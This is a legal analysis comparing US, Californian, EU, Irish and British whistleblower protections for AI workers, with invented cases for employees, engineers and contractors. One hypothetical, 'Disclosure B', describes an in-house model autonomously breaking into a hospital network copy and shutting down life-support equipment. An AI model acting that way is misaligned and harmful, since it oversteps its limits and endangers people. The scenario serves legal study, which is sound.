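Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, a year after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Chris Coons, one of its Democratic sponsors, said that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025). The right-to-warn signatories had started from the same premise.

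The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue and no requirement that the person work on safety. People could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
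- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

The second item would fill the largest gap in existing law because it does not require a violation. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this the bill's most important feature. The wording comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, so courts can draw on decades of cases, and Sayidali and colleagues write that judges have not required an imminent catastrophe. An employee could qualify by describing a concrete danger to ten people, for example, but not by expressing a general fear that the industry is moving too fast.

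Under the bill, an employee could report to a manager, a colleague with power to act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the federal Attorney General or Congress. The bill does not state whether the agency must be American. An employee in San Francisco who warned the EU's AI Office about a dangerous model could argue that the office is a regulatory agency, but a US court might well disagree.

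An employee who suffered retaliation would go through these steps:

1. She files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, whose department applies the procedure and burdens of proof from the whistleblower law for airlines. As in California, she has to show that her report was a contributing factor.
2. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in a federal court and have a jury.
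3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The bill would also stop employers from using contracts, expressly including arbitration agreements, to remove these rights. OpenAI's old exit papers contained both a waiver of whistleblower claims and an arbitration clause. Under the bill, neither could have stopped a former employee from taking a retaliation claim to court.

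### Gaps in the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports the bill but wants Congress to amend it. In the initiative's analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the bill's phrase about a failure to respond appropriately. The 1989 act has no such condition. An employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the company could cite almost any measure it had taken as a defence.

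The tester whose employer has added a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests would have to argue that this response was not "appropriate", even if the danger is specific and substantial. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct qualifies, so she would need to show only that a sensible person in her position could think the filter was inadequate. Still, the phrase reintroduces the argument over the company's judgement that makes Article 55 hard to use in such cases, and it could be deleted with little loss.

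Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, although the states have written most of the AI rules. Someone who reported a breach of California's SB 53 would have federal protection only if the breach also involved a danger or a security weakness, which would be odd for employees of companies whose most detailed duties come from California law.

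The bill also may not protect outside evaluators, because a developer can give an independent testing organisation access to a model without employing its researchers. A researcher might have no remedy under the bill if the developer responded to a critical report by pressing the organisation to remove them. A similar problem arose under Sarbanes-Oxley. Senators who wrote its whistleblower section complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed parent company. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries.

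Double pay may also fall short of what an employee loses. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and would have received another $1 million in equity during the year she was out of work. If a court counts only the salary, double pay comes to $600,000, less than half of the $1.3 million she would have earned. She could claim the equity as compensation, but the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity expressly. They also propose protecting immigration status, since an employer can use it to intimidate a foreign researcher without cutting her pay.

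Finally, the bill has no fines for retaliation. A company that loses pays the employee's damages and costs, which could be trivial beside its revenue. The proposed amendment would allow a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $400 million for a developer with $40 billion in revenue. The company would certainly take a penalty that large seriously, but it seems excessive for a single retaliatory dismissal unless regulators reserved the upper end for deliberate campaigns to silence staff.

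### Progress in Congress

As of May 2026, the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50 listed the bill's last action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

Grassley and Coons then tried a faster route, an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress treats this annual defence bill as essential, so sponsors often attach other proposals to it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, number 6115, on 24 June with the note "ordered to lie on the table". This means senators could take it up later, not that they had debated or approved it. Hundreds of other amendments received the same treatment.

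Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792. They count its coverage of contractors as an improvement, although S. 1792 already includes independent contractors.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and there is no sign that senators had adopted the whistleblower amendment. Negotiators can still add an amendment to such a bill during the final negotiations, but they can also drop one without a vote.

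The third federal text is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists whistleblower protections among the draft's provisions, along with mandatory outside audits and a clause overriding certain state AI laws.

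In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another member wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident. By October the FRONTIER Act was the main AI safety bill in Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The earlier draft therefore matters much less, and it is unclear how much of its whistleblower section remains in the newer bill. None of the federal measures appears to have become law by early December 2026.

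Federal legislation could even reduce protection in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports but not its employment rules, a covered employee could still report a catastrophic risk, but there would be fewer violations to report. Such a law is a realistic possibility. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, though the company has promised to rewrite that part.

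### The 2024 demands

The table compares the right-to-warn letter's four demands with a law, SB 53, and a bill, S. 1792. The defence amendment would give much the same results as S. 1792.

| Demand in the 2024 letter | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on risk-related criticism, and no threats to vested equity | Partly: contracts cannot block protected reports | Partly: contracts cannot waive whistleblower rights |
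| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly: anonymous internal process at large developers, with reports to directors | No new channel, but protects reports to regulators |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public | No, apart from notices about rights | No |
| No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | No | No |

On the first demand, neither text forbids non-disparagement clauses outright. A company could still hold a former employee to a promise not to criticise it in a newspaper, and could offer money for that promise, but it could not use the clause against a protected report. S. 1792 also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from excluding a former employee from a share sale because she had gone to a regulator.

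The two American texts fall furthest short on the fourth demand, protection for public disclosure. The Directive grants it under strict conditions, while both American texts omit it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add it for cases where other reports have failed or would be futile, or where a serious danger is imminent, which is close to Article 15 of the Directive. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for the omission, but S. 1792 already lets employees report to any member of Congress, who may have good reason to publicise what they hear.

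### The dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and gave the reason as "sexual discrimination against a male employee", while she denies discriminating against him.

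SB 53 had just taken effect, but it probably would not have protected her for objecting. Sexual content can seriously harm children, but that harm is not a single incident with more than 50 victims involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model out of control. She would have needed to show that the launch violated the act or some other law.

S. 1792 would have given her a better chance if it had been in force. She could have argued that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and that the company had not responded appropriately. A complaint to a manager would have been enough. She would then have had to link the complaint to her dismissal, and the short interval between them would have helped.

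The company would answer that it dismissed her because of the discrimination complaint, and the case would depend on dates and documents. Suppose, to use invented dates, that the male colleague complained in October, the company began an investigation at once, and the executive first objected to the launch in November. OpenAI would have strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But if nobody looked into her conduct until a week after her objection, and the company had only warned other managers for similar behaviour, a jury might well conclude that the complaint was a pretext. A court would need to know these details, and nearly all of them would be in the company's files.

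A company may have a genuine complaint against an employee but pursue it more eagerly because she has become a nuisance. Under the contributing-factor test, she does not have to prove that her objection was the only or main reason for acting against her. This is a great advantage for whistleblowers, because mixed motives are common and hard to separate.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. A dismissal within weeks would fall inside that period, so the executive would not have to prove that her report caused it. An employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to gain protection, but the company could still rebut the presumption, and an honest employer with a dated complaint and a proper investigation should be able to do so. The colleague who complained also has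 an interest in the rule, because the law should not deter the company from acting on his account if it is true.

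## Two disclosures compared under EU and US rules

A developer with offices in Europe and the United States can receive the same warning from people who work under very different laws. The facts below are invented to compare those laws.

The developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and a subsidiary with 200 staff in Dublin. It has signed the Code and sells models with systemic risk in the EU. Three people test its models: an employee of the Dublin subsidiary, an engineer whom the parent company employs in San Francisco, and a self-employed contractor who works from her flat in London for the Dublin subsidiary. Early in 2027 each of them learns of two problems:

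- Disclosure A: A new model fails a test of whether it would help an amateur to make a nerve agent. The developer releases it anyway, and its report to the AI Office leaves the test out.
- Disclosure B: The developer uses another model only inside the company. In a test on a copy of a hospital network, this model breaks in without human help and shuts down life-support equipment. Managers limit access to 40 people and keep using the model. They have followed the company's published safety framework, and no clear rule forbids what they are doing.

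### Which law governs each person's work

EU courts use *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), or Rome I, to decide which country's law governs an employment contract. Article 8 lets the employer and employee choose the law. If they choose none, the law of the country where the employee habitually works normally applies. Even if they choose another law, the employee keeps any protection that cannot be waived under the law that would otherwise apply.

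The Dublin employee keeps her Irish whistleblower rights even if her contract specifies California law, because Article 24 of the Directive requires member states to ensure that those rights cannot be waived. Koivula and Koch reach the same conclusion for anyone based in the EU under a non-EU contract.

A temporary move does not change the governing law. If the Dublin employee spends six months in San Francisco and then returns, she can keep her Irish protection even if she signs a separate contract with the parent company for those months. By the same rule, the San Francisco engineer would not gain Irish protection by spending six weeks in the Dublin office.

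The engineer ordinarily works in California, so Californian and US federal law govern his job. Rome I lets a court apply its own country's "overriding mandatory provisions", rules so important to the public interest that they apply whatever law governs the contract. But the recitals reserve this for exceptional circumstances, and the engineer would first need a European court willing to hear his case against a Californian employer.

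A different article applies to the contractor because she sells services. Unless the parties chose a law in the contract, it is governed by the law of the place where she runs her business, here English law. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, in its own version of *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), so a London court would start from the same rule.

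The word "contractor" does not determine whether she is an employee, because Rome I does not define "employee", as Aldricus' *The law applicable to individual employment contracts* points out. If the developer sets her hours and directs her work, a court might treat her as one. English law would still apply, but a clause choosing another law could no longer take away her English protections.

Her position under EU rules improves if the contract chooses Irish law. Ireland's amended whistleblower act, reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), covers people who personally perform services for another party's business. But that choice may not be enough, because Rome I applies only to contractual obligations and a court might treat her retaliation claim as a tort, a civil wrong outside the contract.

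### The AI Act's reach over foreign companies

The AI Act binds the Californian parent because the company places its models on the EU market. The AI Office can therefore demand documents from San Francisco and fine the company, but EU employment rights do not necessarily apply to a job there.

The engineer could argue that the EU rules protect him. Article 4 of the Directive does not require a whistleblower to work in the EU, and the AI Act, whose Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, binds foreign providers. But the Directive works through national laws, and its remedies require a national court with jurisdiction over the employer. Koivula and Koch also think the Directive covers only working relationships that EU law governs. The engineer should assume that the Directive does not protect him.

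He can still send the AI Office a report. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Karl Koch's view that US practice is similar, since US regulators accept tips from abroad even though they have little power to protect the people who send them. The comparison is fair, except that the SEC can pay a foreign whistleblower, while the AI Office can offer only confidentiality.

### Disclosure A: the missing test

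The company has almost certainly breached the AI Act, because the documentation that Article 53 requires for a model with systemic risk must include evaluation results. Releasing the model without dealing with the failed test probably also breaches Article 55.

The Dublin employee has a strong case. Irish law covers a failure to comply with any legal obligation, wherever the failure happens and whichever country imposes the obligation, so it does not matter that the parent company wrote the report in California. She can tell her own employer, and she can also go directly to the parent if she reasonably believes that the wrongdoing is mainly the parent's.

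If she prefers to report to the AI Office, section 7B of the Irish act protects her only on the added condition that she has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. The act copies the Directive's list of EU laws into a schedule. The Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), a table of amendments, shows no entry for the AI Act by 8 May 2026. Even if the schedule still omits the AI Act, Article 87 should make her belief that the information is within scope reasonable.

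She also has to choose the right AI Office, because Ireland now has its own. The Irish law on AI came into operation on 31 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* describes a plan to make the Irish office a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces the AI Act's rules on AI systems.

Irish law protects reports to "prescribed persons", regulators whom a minister has named to receive them. The Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* added the heads of the gambling and maritime regulators in June 2026, but nobody for AI. Unless a later order has named the Irish AI Office, the employee would be safer reporting to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner or the EU's AI Office.

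In San Francisco, SB 53 protects the engineer if he reports the release of the model as a danger, because expert-level help with a chemical weapon is one of the act's catastrophic risks. A report of the omission is less clearly protected, because the company misled a European regulator under a European law, and SB 53 protects reports of legal violations only if the law violated is SB 53 itself. But the act bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they follow their safety frameworks, and it has no exception for statements to foreign authorities. If the framework promised the test that the developer left out, he has a reasonable argument that the company's report to the AI Office also violated California law. His argument is stronger if the company also left the test out of what it published in California.

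Whether he reports the danger or the omission, SB 53 protects him only if he reports it to a recipient the law covers, such as California's Attorney General, a federal authority or his manager. The AI Office could make the most use of his information, but SB 53 does not protect a report to it. If the company dismissed him for contacting the AI Office, the dismissal would count against the company under the Code but would not give him a claim.

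The contractor can use the AI Office's tool because she has a professional connection to the developer. If Irish law governs her relationship with the subsidiary, she can probably claim the same protection as the employee. If English law governs it, the Directive probably does not help her, but the British whistleblower law in the Employment Rights Act 1996 might, because it covers breaches of legal obligations and some people who are not employees. A contractor who runs a business with many clients is less likely to qualify.

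### Disclosure B: a dangerous model inside the company

The hospital test is harder to fit into EU law, since it is unclear whether Article 55 covers a model that the developer uses only in-house. The Dublin employee does not have to show that it does, because the Irish act also covers danger to the health or safety of any individual. She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show that the danger exists or is likely. The company will answer that harm is unlikely while only 40 people can use the model. She could reply that one of the 40 could misuse it, or that the model could act by itself.

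Her job may also take her disclosure outside the Irish act, which excludes matters that it is the worker's function to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. Finding dangerous abilities is a tester's function, and she works for the Dublin subsidiary, while the parent company runs the model. The company could therefore argue that the exclusion applies. That argument would be much weaker if the subsidiary's own staff used the model or had helped decide to keep it running.

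The choice of recipient matters more here than for the missing test. The Commissioner can receive a report about a danger even if no rule has been broken, but section 7B protects a report to the EU's AI Office only if the employee reasonably believes that the matter falls within the Directive's scope. She could argue that her belief is reasonable because Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development and lawyers disagree about in-house use. The Commissioner is still the safer choice, even though the AI Office knows more about AI models.

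Here too, the engineer in San Francisco can report a danger under SB 53 without naming a broken rule. The model carried out the attack without human oversight, and a single attack of this kind on a large hospital could kill more than 50 people. He can report it to the Attorney General or to his manager.

He has this protection because his job is to assess such risks, and he would probably lack it if he trained models instead. The federal bill S. 1792 would protect him in either job, but he would have to argue that limiting access to 40 people was not an appropriate response.

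The answer could also change if he worked in another state. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that many states have had whistleblower protections for decades, but that their effectiveness varies widely.

For the contractor, the governing law again matters most. Irish law would give her much the same health and safety argument as it would give the employee. British law also covers danger to health or safety, if she counts as a worker under it. If neither law protects her, she can still report anonymously to the AI Office, although a company that gave only 40 people access to the model might easily guess who sent the report.

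### Proof and remedies after a dismissal

Suppose that six weeks after a report the company dismisses the employee or the engineer, or ends the contractor's contract.

In Dublin, once the employee shows that she made a report and lost her job, the Directive shifts the burden of proof to the company. Irish law also presumes that a disclosure is protected unless proven otherwise. This would be especially useful for the hospital test, because the company would have to prove that her report fell outside the act. The act also provides for compensation, and for interim relief while an unfair dismissal claim is pending.

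The engineer in San Francisco has more to prove at the start, because he must show that a protected report contributed to his dismissal. The company has to meet SB 53's demanding standard of proof only after he has shown this.

If he had sent the missing test to the Attorney General and the AI Office on the same day, the company would say that it dismissed him for giving confidential documents to a foreign regulator. The court would have to decide whether that was a legitimate reason, which SB 53 does not specify. If he had told only the AI Office, he would have no claim under SB 53.

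The contractor cannot claim unfair dismissal because she is not an employee, but the Directive lists early termination of a contract for services as a form of retaliation. If the Irish act applies, she can sue in tort for her losses. Otherwise she depends on British law or on her contract, which may let the developer end it with a month's notice and no explanation.

| Who reports what | Is the content covered? | Protected recipients | Proof after a dismissal | Remedy |
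|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin employee, missing test | Yes | Company, EU AI Office, Irish Commissioner | Company must justify the dismissal | Interim relief, compensation |
| Dublin employee, hospital test | Probably, as a danger to health or safety | Company, Irish Commissioner; EU AI Office less certain | Company must justify the dismissal or disprove that the report was protected | Interim relief, compensation |
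| San Francisco engineer, missing test | Yes for the danger from the released model; the omission only if it also violates US or Californian law | Attorney General, federal authority, manager; not the EU AI Office | Engineer shows a contributing factor; company then needs clear and convincing evidence | Temporary relief, legal fees |
| San Francisco engineer, hospital test | Yes, because he works on safety | Attorney General, federal authority, manager; not the EU AI Office | Same as for the missing test | Temporary relief, legal fees |
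| London contractor, missing test | Probably under Irish law, if it applies; perhaps under British law | As for the Dublin employee, if Irish law applies | Company must justify ending the contract, if Irish law applies | Damages, if Irish law applies |
| London contractor, hospital test | Less certain under Irish law; perhaps under British law | As for the Dublin employee, if Irish law applies | Same as for the missing test | Damages, if Irish law applies |

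### An exit agreement offered in Dublin and San Francisco

Now suppose instead that the Dublin employee and the San Francisco engineer both resign. Each holds vested units worth $1.5 million in an American company linked to the parent. Each receives the same agreement, an invented one that resembles OpenAI's papers of 2024, and has 60 days to sign it:

1. The leaver will never criticise the company.
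2. The leaver will keep the agreement and all confidential information secret.
3. The leaver gives up all existing claims, including claims for retaliation.
4. Disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco under California law.
5. The company will cancel the vested units of anyone who refuses to sign or breaks the agreement.

In Dublin, term 3 cannot remove the employee's whistleblower claims, and term 4 cannot force her to take them to arbitration. Article 24 of the Directive rules out both, and section 23 of the Irish act forbids contracting out of its protections. Article 24 mentions only arbitration agreements made before a dispute, so she could probably still agree to arbitrate once a dispute had begun. Terms 1 and 2 remain, but the company cannot use them against a legally protected report or disclosure.

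The company might argue that the choice of California law in term 4 overrides all this. Rome I prevents the choice from having that effect if the exit agreement counts as part of her employment contract, which seems likely because she received it only as an employee.

Term 5 is more difficult because Rome I does not cover questions of company law, such as a company's internal organisation, and her units are a stake in an American company. The law of that company's home state may therefore decide whether it can cancel them. But if the company cancels them because she reported the missing test, that is retaliation, and she can claim their value as compensation even if American company law allows the cancellation.

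If she has reported nothing and loses the units only for refusing to sign, the cancellation is not retaliation, because no report prompted it. The Directive also requires penalties for anyone who hinders or attempts to hinder reporting, which might help her. A threat to take $1.5 million from anyone who reveals confidential information could hinder reporting if the agreement has no exception for protected reports. The company could avoid the problem by adding a one-sentence exception, and could still demand silence about everything else.

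The engineer in San Francisco has a weaker position. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, but its definition of that term does not mention former employees, and he signs after resigning. The SEC's rule protects reports to the SEC, and section 12964.5 of California's Government Code restricts separation agreements that would prevent people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Neither clearly covers a warning about the hospital test, which broke no law.

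Terms 3 and 4 would probably bind him in most disputes. S. 1792 would stop the company from using them against a retaliation claim under the bill, but Congress has not passed it. As for term 5, California forbids employers from withholding owed wages until an employee signs a release. It is unclear whether vested units count as wages, so he might lose them if he refused to sign.

### Criticism that reports no breach

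Suppose both people sign. A year later, each publishes an article arguing that the industry is moving too fast and that this company does not take safety seriously. The articles contain no confidential information and report no breach of law.

The Directive does not protect the Dublin author, because she has not disclosed information on a breach. SB 53 does not protect the San Francisco author, and S. 1792 would not either. The company could accuse both authors of breaking term 1 and try to cancel their units.

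A judge or arbitrator might refuse to enforce a lifelong ban, or might find the loss of $1.5 million disproportionate to the harm one article could do. The Dublin author could also rely on freedom of expression, as Heinisch did. But neither author can predict whether these arguments from general law would succeed, and whistleblower law doesn't settle the matter in either place. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity because of media coverage, while the law offered him little protection. For criticism of this kind, that is still largely true in both the EU and the US.

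The result changes if the Dublin author adds a paragraph about the missing test. She is protected for that paragraph if she meets the conditions in Article 15, for example because she told the AI Office first and it took no appropriate action in time. The company could not then take action against her over that paragraph, but it could still try to enforce term 1 over the rest of the article.
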